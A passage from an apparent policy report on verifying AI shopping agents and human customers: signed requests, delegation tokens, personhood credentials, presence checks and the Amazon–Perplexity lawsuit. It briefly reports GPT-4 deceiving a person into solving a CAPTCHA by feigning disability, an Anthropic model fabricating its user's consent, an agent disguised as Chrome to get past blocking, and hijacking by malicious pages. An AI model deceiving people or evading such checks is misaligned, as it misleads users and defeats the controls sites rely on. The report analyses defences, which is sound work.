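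Hidden scores let most people skip the puzzle. If the shop showed it only in sessions its detector had flagged, 9,800 human sessions would include it, and the total time would fall to about 84 hours. But the burden would then fall on the people the detector misjudges, who may well include users of assistive technology, and they are among the customers least able to pass a difficult visual test.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may place a disproportionate burden on people with disabilities and call for more work on alternatives. Their 98.8% success rate comes from a small study and isn't broken down by disability. All 27 of their CAPTCHA types rely on sight. A blind customer couldn't judge the direction of a shadow, and someone who is colour-blind might struggle to count objects by colour. Process checks like those in *HLL* could exclude more people, since a customer who uses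 a keyboard may reach the right answer without dragging a pointer as the check expects.

A shop that uses visual puzzles should also offer another kind of test, such as one based on sound. But agents could choose that test too, so the CAPTCHA would be only as strong as the easier test. If the shop makes both very hard, it shuts out customers who have trouble with either, and an agent still gets through if its user is willing to solve the test for it.

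## Signed requests and delegated credentials for agents

A service can ask agents to prove which agents they are, instead of asking visitors to prove that they are human. Cryptography makes this proof very hard to fake. The method works only for agents whose operators want them to be recognized, but some of the largest operators do.

### Operator, user and permission

Suppose OpenAI's cloud browser sends a shop an order for a $45 kettle, with a signature and a valid login cookie. The signature shows that OpenAI's system sent the order, but not which user asked for it. The cookie shows whose account the agent is using, but not whether the account holder allowed it to. If the user had told the agent to spend no more than $30, the shop would still receive the same signature and cookie.

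A shop that wants to know all of this needs a separate proof for each question.

| Question | Possible proof | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which operator runs the agent? | The operator's signature on the request | Whether any user asked for this |
| For whom does the agent act? | A token from a login provider that identifies the user | What the user allowed |
| What may the agent do? | A token that lists the user's permissions | Whether the shop agrees |

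The last gap concerns policy rather than proof. A Harvard JOLT Digest article on Amazon's dispute with Perplexity argues that the user's delegation should determine whom an agent acts for, and the platform's permission where it may act.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a scheme for proving which operator sent a request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It works in four steps:

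1. The operator generates a key pair. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone with the public key can check those signatures but can't make new ones.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a file on its own website.
3. For each request, the agent's software signs at least the shop's domain name (or the full address of the page) and the web address where the shop can find the key. The signature also covers the time of signing, an expiry time and a label for the key. All this travels in three extra lines of the request.
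4. The shop fetches the key from that address, or uses a copy it fetched recently, and checks the signature and the expiry time.

Google's agent, for example, gives its address as agent.bot.goog. Anyone could write that address in a request, so the draft forbids a shop from acting on it until the shop has matched the signature to a key from Google's site. If the site is down, the shop should treat the request as unverified rather than falsely signed.

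The expiry time matters because someone who copies a signed request can send it again. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of 24 hours at most. A signature that covers only the shop's domain name works for any page of that shop until it expires, so they advise operators to sign the specific page and type of request too. Even then, the signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which would usually contain an order's quantity and delivery address. An operator can add a digest of the body (a short code that changes if the contents change), but the draft leaves this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages. A shop that takes orders from agents would be wise to require the digest.

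If a thief steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its site, but each shop keeps accepting the stolen key until it refreshes its copy. The draft has no faster way to cancel a key.

A valid signature proves only that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show whether the agent is harmless or has permission. An operator with a bad record can drop its address and start again with another. Meunier and Major designed the scheme for honest operators that want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

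The draft could still settle some disputes about whose agent sent a request. When Cloudflare attributed traffic to Perplexity, Perplexity blamed BrowserBase's customers, and the shared cloud browser made it hard to tell whose traffic it was. The draft lets a request carry two signatures, one from the agent's operator and one from the company that runs the browser. If both had signed, a site could have seen which customer's agent was using the browser.

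### Who signs and who checks

The scheme is in use but isn't yet a standard. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page shows that the working group planned to send its specifications for approval in April 2026, but the group adopted the current draft only on September 1, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The draft expires on March 5, 2027 unless the group replaces or updates it, and its details may change. Some operators still send a header in an older format.

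In August 2025, Cloudflare announced its first group of signed agents, which Lee listed in *The age of agents*: ChatGPT agent, the cloud browsers Browserbase and Anchor Browser, and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Google's *Changelog* dates the company's guidance on signed requests to May 4, 2026, when some of its agents were starting to sign. Google still calls signing experimental, signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses.

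More companies can check signatures than send them. Besides Cloudflare and Akamai, the hosting company Vercel and the web firewall in Amazon's cloud check them for customers, according to Elimelech in *web-bot-auth*. A small shop that uses one of these services doesn't need to write its own code to check signatures.

Signing requests is harder for local agents. If every copy of a browser such as Comet contained the operator's private key, a user could extract the key and sign anything in the operator's name. Giving each user a separate key would avoid that, but the draft warns that a key tied to one person could be used to track them across sites. The problem may be solvable, since Goose, which Block designed to run locally, was among the first signers. But under Cloudflare's definition of a signed agent, the infrastructure or remote browsing platform behind the agent is expected to do the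 signing, and a browser on the user's laptop has no such platform.

### A token in place of a password

Web Bot Auth deliberately leaves out the user and the user's permissions. Another family of standards, built around OAuth 2.0, covers those.

OAuth lets a person give one service limited access to their account at another. Suppose a traveller wants a calendar app to read their airline bookings. The app sends the traveller to the airline's login page, where they sign in and approve the request. The airline then gives the app a token, a string of characters that allows it to read bookings and nothing else. The app never receives the password, and the traveller can cancel the token without changing the password.

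*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses three tokens to extend this to agents. The first, which ordinary logins already use, identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The third, a delegation token, is new. The user signs it to authorise that particular agent. It refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do, when the permission ends and how to check whether the user has cancelled it.

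To set this up, the user logs in to an identity provider, a company that confirms people's identities to other sites, and registers the agent there. The operator's software could register the agent in the background. When the agent presents its tokens, the shop checks them with the provider before granting access.

Permissions are fairly easy to write for things a computer can list, such as accounts, files and sums of money, but a task like "find me a decent kettle" is much harder to define. South and colleagues therefore want the firm limits to apply to resources, because ordinary software can enforce those limits even if someone tricks the model. A model could translate the user's plain instructions into the limits, and the user would check the result. South and colleagues also warn that people who get too many approval requests start to grant them without reading.

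A payment scheme can go further and tie the permission to one exact transaction. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe one from their company, ChainIT, in *Provable Authority*. A person or organisation first grants the agent a mandate, a verifiable record of the permitted purpose, payees, spending limits and dates. When the agent proposes a payment, the system computes a digest of its details, including the payee and amount, and checks the payment against the mandate. If it passes, the system issues a credential that works once, for that payment only. If the payee is new or the amount too high, a person has to approve the exact details with a biometric check. This is a vendor's account of its own design, so it doesn't show how well mandates work in practice.

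### One purchase under $50

Suppose a shop accepts delegation tokens, and a user signs one for buying a kettle. The token allows one named agent to place one order at this shop, for less than $50 including delivery, shipped to the user's saved address. It expires at the end of Friday.

| What the agent tries | Shop's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A $44 kettle with $5 delivery | Accept | The total is $49 |
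| A $47 kettle with $5 delivery | Refuse | The total is $52 |
| A $12 descaler, after buying the kettle | Refuse | The token allowed one order |
| A $44 kettle to a new address | Refuse | The token covers only the saved address |
| Cancelling a subscription | Refuse | The token covers only an order |
| A $44 kettle on Saturday | Refuse | The token has expired |
| A $30 toaster | Accept | The token doesn't limit the type of product |

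The shop accepts the toaster order because the user's purpose was never written in a form the shop could check. The user could have added "kettles only", but no token can express every preference, and the agent might still buy a bad kettle for $49.

The shop should also refuse the token if a different agent presents it. To do this, it has to check that the named agent signed the request, so proof of permission depends on proof of identity. Without that check, anyone who copied the token could spend the user's $50.

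An agent could also overspend by sending two $30 orders at the same instant, because the shop's servers might approve both before either records that the token is spent. Blackburn and colleagues prevent this by reserving the money before they issue the credential, so that two requests can't use the same allowance.

With these checks, a malicious web page that takes control of the agent can waste less than $50 at this shop, far less than it could if the agent had the user's whole session.

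But this protection fails if the agent can also use the user's logged-in browser, where it could still place the $52 order. A user who wants to limit an agent can prevent this by giving it the token and never signing it in. The shop can't make the user do that, so delegation tokens protect users from their agents much better than they protect shops from users who don't want to declare an agent.

### What a missing signature shows

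A signature can prove that a request came from a declared agent's operator, but a missing signature doesn't prove that it came from a person. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, because most requests are unsigned. Even some of Google's declared agent traffic is unsigned. The working group's charter also excludes work on distinguishing bots that don't participate from other visitors.

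A shop can't simply refuse unsigned requests, any more than it can demand agent IDs, because its human customers' browsers don't sign anything.

Signatures make it easier to identify agents whose operators are open about using them. In the earlier example, 20,000 of a shop's million sessions belong to agents. If 60% of those agents now sign, the shop can set 12,000 sessions aside, which leaves 8,000 agents among 988,000 unsigned sessions, or about 0.8%. If it runs the same detector on the rest, catching 95% of agents and wrongly flagging 1% of people, it will flag 7,600 agents and 9,800 people. More than half of the flagged sessions now belong to people, up from about a third, because the agents that were easiest to identify have left the pool. The detector is as accurate as before and wrongly flags the same number of people. The remaining agents may also be harder to catch, since some of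 their operators are trying to hide.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues favour wide access for agents in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), but they accept that an unidentified agent with valid credentials looks the same as a malicious bot. They conclude that agents should have to identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a person could have visited anonymously, the agent would show only that somebody had authorised it. Identification would have to be a legal duty, because a system for signing requests can't make an unwilling operator use it.

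### A test that only agents pass

*Proof-of-Agentness* proposes a reverse CAPTCHA that admits AI agents and keeps out simple scripts. Scripts can flood a service with junk at almost no cost, whereas running an agent requires paying for a model's computing time. The visitor gets a made-up text of about 600 to 1,100 words and a question that requires understanding it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly.

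The test doesn't expose an agent that hides, because such an agent has no reason to take it. If a shop gave the test to everyone, an agent posing as a human customer could ignore it or answer wrongly, as many customers would. A pass also doesn't identify the operator or the user. It may not show that a model still controls the client, since the client could use a model to pass the test and then switch to a script.

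The same study also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour, which could in principle catch agents that hide what they are. None of its four classifiers confused people with agents or scripts, but the test set contained only 24 visits by people, all from four participants. Even if those visits had been independent, a detector that wrongly flags about 12% of human visits would have had about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 24.

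### Open banking as a test of better access

If a service can't force agents to declare themselves, it may be able to encourage them to. Declaring is more worthwhile if it means no CAPTCHAs, fewer blocked pages and reliable spending limits. Banking offers a rough test of whether this works, because financial apps used to do what browser agents do now.

An app that wanted to show customers their spending would ask for their bank username and password, then log in as the customer and copy the figures from the page. This is called screen scraping. It was undisclosed delegation, because the customer had agreed to it but the bank often hadn't. Open banking gives apps a separate interface, where they identify themselves and use a limited token.

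Since September 2019, technical standards under the EU's second Payment Services Directive have required banks to let licensed apps connect, and required the apps to identify themselves. A bank can build a separate interface or adapt its customer website. If a separate interface fails, an app may sometimes use the customer's login page instead, but it must identify itself there too. The UK adopted these rules as an EU member and largely kept them after leaving. In 2017, its competition authority also ordered the nine largest banks to build a common interface.

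In both places, then, an app that secretly logs in to a payment account as the customer is breaking the rules. The practice may continue, though, because the rules don't cover accounts such as pensions and mortgages, and some apps may break the rules that do apply.

The United States has moved more slowly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) completed a rule under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act in October 2024. The rule was due to take effect from April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. It would have required banks, starting with the largest, to share account data with authorised companies through secure interfaces, according to PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms*. But a lawsuit challenged the rule, and the bureau's new leadership decided to reconsider it. The *Section 1033 Status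 Tracker* lists a November 2025 report that a Kentucky court had barred the bureau from enforcing it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the CFPB had sent a new proposal to the White House for review, but the text wasn't yet public.

Data-access fees may be central to the CFPB's open banking rewrite, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. The fees matter for agents too, because if a bank charges for the declared route while a customer's password still works for free, apps have a reason to go back to passwords.

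The European precedent is encouraging, but it gives only limited support to the idea that agents will identify themselves if they are given good access. European law required banks to provide better access and apps to identify themselves, and an app that refused could lose its licence. The same standards required stronger checks at login, which made a stored password less useful. It is therefore hard to say how much the better access achieved by itself.

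The banking result is harder to repeat with shopping agents. Amazon and Target can refuse an agent altogether, and operators have no reason to use a declared route if it leads to a refusal. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no licence that could be revoked. Banks that opened their interfaces were mostly sharing information, whereas a shop may object to the purchase itself. The precedent fits best where the service is willing to serve agents and established companies operate them, as is already the case for many cloud agents.

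### Who decides which agents count

A signature helps an agent only if sites trust the signer. Most sites won't investigate thousands of operators themselves, so they will probably rely on a list that someone else keeps. Whoever keeps that list will have some power over who can build a working agent.

Cloudflare is the obvious candidate. Lee explains that operators apply through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard and must comply with its policy on signed agents. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that signatures are the right basis but objects that this arrangement makes Cloudflare the arbiter and strengthens its business position. The journalist Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, also questions Cloudflare's plan for an index of agents it has verified and approved. The worry is reasonable, because a start-up that can't get on the list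 may gain nothing from signing and so have more reason to hide its agents.

The protocol itself lets an operator publish a key on its own website and start signing requests without approval or prior arrangement, and each site can decide whom to trust. Cloudflare has also proposed a common format for registries, so that anyone could write a list of agents and any site could import it, much as sites already share lists of IP addresses. The IETF group has promised to address the effects on the openness of the web.

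These measures make it possible to compete with Cloudflare's list, but they don't ensure that anyone will. Site owners tend to keep default settings, and a newcomer's agent gains little from appearing on a list that few sites use. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) suggests a different approach that would let sites admit bots and limit their rate without tying a request to a specific sender. That would protect privacy and might make it harder to favour particular operators, though somebody would presumably still decide which bots qualify.

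A shop can be a gatekeeper too, especially if it has its own agent to promote. Pattison and colleagues argue that a platform should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, such as fraud or overloaded servers, and only as far as necessary. They reject protecting a competitive position as a reason and doubt that protecting advertising revenue is a good one. Under their principles, Amazon could still block an agent that placed fraudulent orders, but it would struggle to justify a blanket ban on agents that buy what customers ask for.

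## Proof of personhood and proof of a person's presence

Signed requests don't help a service identify an agent whose operator won't sign them. The service can instead require people to prove they are people, and treat anyone who doesn't as a possible agent. An agent then gains little by hiding, because visitors who prove nothing get worse treatment.

Some large platforms already do this with accounts they suspect. Reddit asks accounts that show signs of automated posting to pass a check such as Face ID, and may restrict those that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit therefore still needs a detector to choose which accounts to check. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) reports a similar test at X. Facebook announced a face scan in July, according to Christoffel's *Facebook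 announces face scanning to confirm you’re a human* (2026).

### Four things a proof might show

A service that wants "proof of a human" could want any of four things:

1. **Existence:** a real person is behind the account.
2. **Uniqueness:** that person isn't also behind other accounts that the service counts separately.
3. **Presence:** a person is there now.
4. **Action:** that person, and not an agent, is choosing and carrying out the steps.

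When a cloud agent orders a kettle while its user is asleep, the account belongs to a real person and may be their only one, but that person is neither present nor acting. If the shop asks for a fingerprint, the user can wake up, touch the phone and go back to sleep, so the fingerprint proves presence only for about a second. Someone who types every order by hand from five accounts is present and acting, but the five accounts don't belong to five different people.

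A ban on agents depends on the fourth property, but Reddit wants less than that. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, has asked whether there is "actually a human using Reddit right now", whatever tools they use, which is a question about presence (quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*). In the later announcement, which Slashdot quotes, the aim was to confirm that a person is behind the account, which requires only existence. Reddit lets people post text that AI wrote, so it doesn't need to show who composed it.

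### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out a design for proving the first two properties without giving a name. An issuer, which could be a government, a company or a charity, gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then use it at many services, and neither the issuer nor the services can trace the holder from one to the next, even if they pool their records. The paper sketches one way to build this:

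1. The person enrols. The issuer checks that they are real and haven't enrolled before, using an identity document, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or people already enrolled who vouch for them.
2. The person's device creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys.
3. When a shop asks for proof, the device shows that it holds a private key matching some key on the list, without revealing which. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true while disclosing nothing else.
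4. The device also computes a number for that shop:

n = f(private key, shop)

The function f always gives the same n for the same key and shop, and the shop can't work backwards from n to the key. If the customer tries to open a second account with the same credential, the shop sees the same n and can refuse. A different shop receives a different number, so the two can't match their customers. The proof also has to show that n came from the key in step 3, or a customer could make up a new number for each account.

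The issuer needn't know which credential belongs to whom. It can record that someone has used a particular passport to enrol without recording which key they received.

Adler and colleagues relied on the fact that AI in 2024 could not pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. Whether AI can break the cryptography depends on the particular algorithms, and an issuer would have to replace any that proved weak.

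Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, so a shop that accepts three issuers may end up with three accounts for one person. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer would have too much power, and three accounts are far less useful to a fraudster than 100.

### What the designers say about agents

The same paper lists delegation to AI as one of the main uses of these credentials. A person could vouch for an agent, and a marketplace would then know that the agent was acting for a real person. If the agent caused harm and the person did nothing about it, the marketplace could suspend that person's right to vouch. The marketplace could also tell that several agents bidding on the same item belonged to one person, without knowing who that was. Someone who wanted to sue would still need the person's name, which the credential doesn't supply.

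Adler and colleagues think this could work even if vouching is voluntary. People with trustworthy agents have a reason to vouch for them, so an agent without a voucher starts to look suspicious. But this assumes the marketplace knows it is dealing with an agent. An undeclared agent in a customer's session looks like a customer without a credential, and almost no customers have one.

The paper discusses undisclosed delegation mostly in footnotes. One gives the example of a dating app that bans members from letting an AI chat for them. The paper acknowledges that the app "may have a difficult time" noticing if a member signs up with a credential and then hands the account to an AI. The app would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours, so it would be back to detecting agents by their behaviour.

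The paper's main defence of the credential is that it limits scale. A person who uses an agent to deceive people on a dating app does less damage with one profile than with hundreds, and can't keep returning after a suspension. That is a good answer for fake reviews and large numbers of false accounts, which the paper is mostly about, but it doesn't help a shop that wants no purchases by agents at all.

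### World ID and agents that carry it

The most prominent working system is World ID, from World, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of check: a selfie, a government identity document, and an iris scan at a device called the Orb. Each company that accepts World ID decides which level to require. The choice matters because, as Adler and colleagues warn, AI can already fake a selfie with a matching driving licence. World's "Proof of Human" still requires the Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

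World said in March 2026 that it had verified nearly 18 million people, and in October that more than 18 million held a Proof of Human, according to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026). Growth between those months seems to have been slow. Axios cites roughly 1.1 million users in North America, so an American shop that admitted only Proof of Human holders would lose nearly all its customers.

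In March, World also released AgentKit, which lets a holder attach their World ID to an agent. This shows a website that a distinct person has authorised the agent, without revealing who that person is. The product chief of Tools for Humanity, World's main developer, compared this to a power of attorney, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, an engineer said that payment alone can't ration scarce goods fairly, because agents that can pay can buy up everything. AgentKit lets a seller limit purchases per person, even when agents do the buying.

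World demonstrated this by offering 500 hats, one per verified person. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders, and all 500 hats were claimed. Unchained reports that creating extra agents did not make anyone eligible for extra hats. This was World's own promotion and little was at stake, so it shows that the mechanism works but not that it withstands people who are determined to cheat. The mechanism also limited only how many hats each person could get, and agents did every step of the buying, as World intended.

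The October launch offered banks a package that includes this service for agents. World named several investment firms that were helping it explore uses, but no bank that had adopted the package. The package also includes a way to check that a particular person is present. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents* explains that someone joining a Zoom call can use a phone camera to show that they are the same person who enrolled at the Orb. A bank could in principle ask for this before a large transfer, but it would learn only that the right person was there, not who decided to make the transfer.

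### Fingerprints, payment approvals and device checks

A presence check is a step designed to require a person to act physically at that moment. Passkeys are the most common kind on the web. A passkey is a key pair created for one website, and the private key stays on the user's device or in a password manager. At login, the website sends a random challenge. The device asks for a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, which it does not send to the website. It then signs the challenge and reports that it checked the user.

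Huffman calls this kind of check "the most lightweight way" to verify a human, since someone has to touch or look at something. It is good evidence of presence when the device asks for a fingerprint, but weaker when it asks for a PIN, because an agent that knows the PIN may be able to type it. Passkeys don't show uniqueness, because one person can create many, and Adler and colleagues note that even hardware keys aren't scarce enough for that. They also don't show which person was there, since a housemate's fingerprint may unlock the phone too.

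Timing matters as well. If the shop asks for the passkey only at login, an agent can do everything after that.

A bank can instead tie the check to a specific payment. The user's phone shows "Pay $45 to" and the shop's name, and asks for a fingerprint. The approval is valid only for that amount and payee, so the bank will refuse it if an agent, or a malicious page controlling one, changes either. European payment rules call this dynamic linking and require it for most online payments that need strong authentication. According to Blackburn and colleagues, Google's Agent Payments Protocol does something similar for agents by binding the user's signed approval to a digest of the transaction.

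This is stronger than a passkey at login because it covers a particular act. An agent can make up its user's consent, as Anthropic's model did in internal use, but it can't produce a signature that requires the user's finger. The bank therefore knows that the person approved the payment, though not whether the person or the agent chose the kettle.

Device attestation is a statement, signed by a chip in a phone or computer, that the device and its software are unmodified. The service checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. By itself this proves none of the four properties, since an agent can operate an unmodified phone. But it makes the other checks harder to fake, because altered software could otherwise report a fingerprint scan that never happened. Many passkeys that sync between a user's devices lack this attestation, so a website has to trust the device's report.

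| Check | Existence | Uniqueness | Presence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential | Yes, at enrolment | Yes, for each issuer | No | No |
| Passkey with fingerprint | Yes | No | Yes, at that moment | No |
| Payment approval with fingerprint | Yes | No | Yes, at that moment | Only the approval itself |
| Device attestation | No | No | No | No |

A service can combine them. A credential together with a fingerprint on an attested phone would be good evidence that a distinct person exists and that somebody was present, but the last column would barely change.

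Vendors are now selling presence checks specifically for agents. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that a company called Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. In April, the login provider Okta and the web-hosting provider Vercel were working with World on tools to verify that a person had approved certain actions by AI systems. These products suit users and employers who want to keep control of an agent, because they want the check to work.

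### The lending problem

All these checks depend on the person being checked not helping the agent get past them. A willing person can enrol, touch the sensor when asked and approve whatever the agent proposes. The cryptography still works correctly in that case, but it doesn't establish who is acting.

Suppose an operator wants 10,000 hidden accounts at a ticket seller. Without a limit per person, it needs 10,000 email addresses and perhaps as many phone numbers, which it can buy in bulk. If the seller requires a personhood credential and allows one account for each, the operator needs 10,000 people to lend theirs. At an invented price of $20 each, that is $200,000, and the operator also has to find the lenders and keep them from talking. More generally, the number of lenders must be at least

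accounts wanted ÷ (accounts allowed per credential × issuers accepted)

If the seller accepts three issuers and every lender has a credential from each, 3,334 lenders are enough.

The seller can make lent accounts harder to use by requiring presence checks. If every account needs a weekly fingerprint that takes the lender 30 seconds, the 10,000 accounts require about 4,300 hours of people's time a year.

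A user who wants one agent to buy one ticket needs only one lender, and can be that lender for free. The weekly fingerprint takes 26 minutes a year, which the user will gladly spend if the agent saves more time than that. A rule against agents constrains this user no more than it did before. If 10,000 separate fans each send an agent, the seller faces as many agents as in the first case.

In the first case one operator controls all the tickets, and in the second they go to 10,000 fans. If the seller was worried about a monopoly, the credential prevents it, much as a cap on all accounts would. But it does very little to stop faster agents from taking all the tickets before fans who click by hand can buy any.

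### People who work for agents, and people who don't read

Paid CAPTCHA-solving services show that people will pass human checks for others for little money. Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" if one credential can verify any number of accounts, with workers passing the check and then handing the accounts to AI. They also cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022, a range too wide to show much more than that the trade exists.

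Borrowing a credential should cost much more than buying a solved puzzle, because the lender has only one credential from each issuer and may lose access to a service that suspends the account. But someone who doesn't use the ticket seller anyway has little to lose by lending. Markets for solved puzzles show that lenders would exist, though they are a poor guide to the price.

The helper may not know that an agent is involved. Adler and colleagues recount a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model that could not yet see images, got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have a disability. This was a single episode, but it shows that an agent can recruit a person by deceiving them, and a presence check would record that person's help as genuine.

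Users may also approve requests without paying attention to them. In 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password kept sending login requests to the contractor's phone. The contractor rejected them at first but eventually accepted one. Many login systems now make people copy a number from the login screen, which prevents this kind of careless approval. This check doesn't stop a user who is at the same screen and wants the agent to get through.

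Careful people can be fooled too. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was an AI-generated fake, according to the Indian Express. The employee would have passed a fingerprint check, because the right person was present and meant to pay. World reasonably presents the case as a reason to verify the other people on such calls. The case also shows that an approval offers little protection when the person giving it has been misled. An agent could mislead its user in the same way by summarising a purchase wrongly.

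A payment approval at least gives the user something to read, while a bare fingerprint prompt may show only the name of the website. South and colleagues' warning about too many requests applies to both. A service that asks only before large or unusual payments will probably get more attention from its users than one that asks about every purchase, but it has to accept that agents will make small purchases unsupervised.

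### Exclusion, surveillance and the power of issuers

Some people can't get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite World Bank figures showing that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and an issuer that relies on iris scans needs a scanner within reach of everyone it means to serve. Adler and colleagues suggest that services offer extra features to people with credentials but not require credentials for basic access. Fortune (2026) warns that opting out may eventually become difficult in parts of the digital economy.

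Keeping the credential optional protects people who lack one, but it also lets agents through. If a customer can buy something without showing the credential, an undeclared agent can too. A shop can let people without credentials prove in person or by telephone that they are human, but agents may take whichever route is easier, as they may when a site offers an alternative to a visual CAPTCHA.

Surveillance is a separate worry, and the cryptography addresses much of it. A service that follows the design learns only that a customer is a person, much less than it would learn from a passport scan. Reddit says it prefers outside tools that keep users' identities from Reddit and their Reddit activity from the verifier, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. But websites can still track people through their browsers, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, and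 few users can check that an issuer has built what it promised. Regulators in several countries have investigated or restricted World's collection of iris data, though some later lifted their restrictions. People may also stop speaking freely if they fear that a credential will expose them, even if it wouldn't.

An issuer also decides who counts as a person for every service that relies on it. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create false people for its own use. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and several competing issuers. Competition gives users an alternative if one issuer refuses them, but it also lets each person hold more accounts. World is in an awkward position because Altman also runs OpenAI, whose agents add to the demand for proof of being human. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI too. They disclose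 this and say they endorse no particular system.

Stolen and sold credentials are easier to deal with than lent ones. If the issuer regularly checks that the holder is the person who enrolled, a stolen or sold credential soon stops working, but someone who lends theirs can turn up for each check. Replacing a lost credential is harder, because the issuer has to cancel the old one, or people could sell their credentials, report them lost and collect new ones. To know which one to cancel, the issuer may have to keep a record linking the credential to the person, which weakens the privacy the design was meant to provide. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates as a partial solution, since a lost credential would then soon expire. Holders would have to renew more often, and if renewal requires a visit in person, those who live far from an issuer would bear most of the burden.

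## Who is accessing the site in law

A shop that can't recognise an undeclared agent may still be able to sue the company behind it. Amazon sued Perplexity under a computer hacking law, and the result depended on whether Perplexity or the user enters Amazon's computers when Perplexity's Comet buys a kettle.

### From the first refusal to the appeal

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. Comet's assistant shopped there anyway. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter dated October 31, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents openly.

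Judge Milan Smith (2026), in the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, centers the dispute on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing that a user had switched on the assistant. Amazon could have used that string to block the assistant. Amazon still identified and blocked it at first, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered its user-agent string to get back in.

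Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued that other companies with agents had respected its right to control access, according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Courthouse News, and gave Amazon's refusal more weight than the user's consent. Perplexity appealed immediately, and Ballard Spahr notes that a series of stays kept the injunction from taking effect.

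Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on August 4. It was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may enter online platforms, according to The Indian Express (*Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*). The lawyer McCarthy had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents, and thinks the appeals judges agreed (*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

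### How the court reached the user

Amazon has to prove five things under the CFAA. Perplexity must have intentionally accessed a computer, without authorisation or beyond it, and obtained information. The computer must be a "protected" one, which covers almost anything connected to the internet, and the loss must come to at least $5,000 in a year. The judges decided only the question of access. Smith's reasoning has five steps:

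1. To access a computer is to enter it, or to enter a part of it such as a folder or database. The Supreme Court defined the word this way in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021.
2. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. That word covers people and companies, but not software.
3. However advanced the assistant is, it is therefore a tool. Amazon has to show that Perplexity uses this tool to enter Amazon's computers.
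4. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's computer and send back instructions. They never contact Amazon's servers directly, and exchanging screenshots and instructions with the user's computer isn't, by itself, entry.
5. On the evidence so far, the user enters Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

Smith took the clearest description of the system from EFF's brief. EFF later welcomed the ruling as "a commonsense technical interpretation" of the law.

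The fourth step is the most debatable. Direct contact can't be the whole test, because a criminal who sends commands to an infected home computer and uses it to log in to a bank has surely broken into the bank, even though only the infected computer contacts it. Amazon made a milder argument of this kind, that Perplexity is responsible for what the assistant does because Perplexity's servers direct it. The difference is presumably that Comet's user, unlike the infected computer's owner, asked for the task to be done. Smith left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the assistant in such a way as to enter Amazon's servers, but he didn't say how much control that would take.

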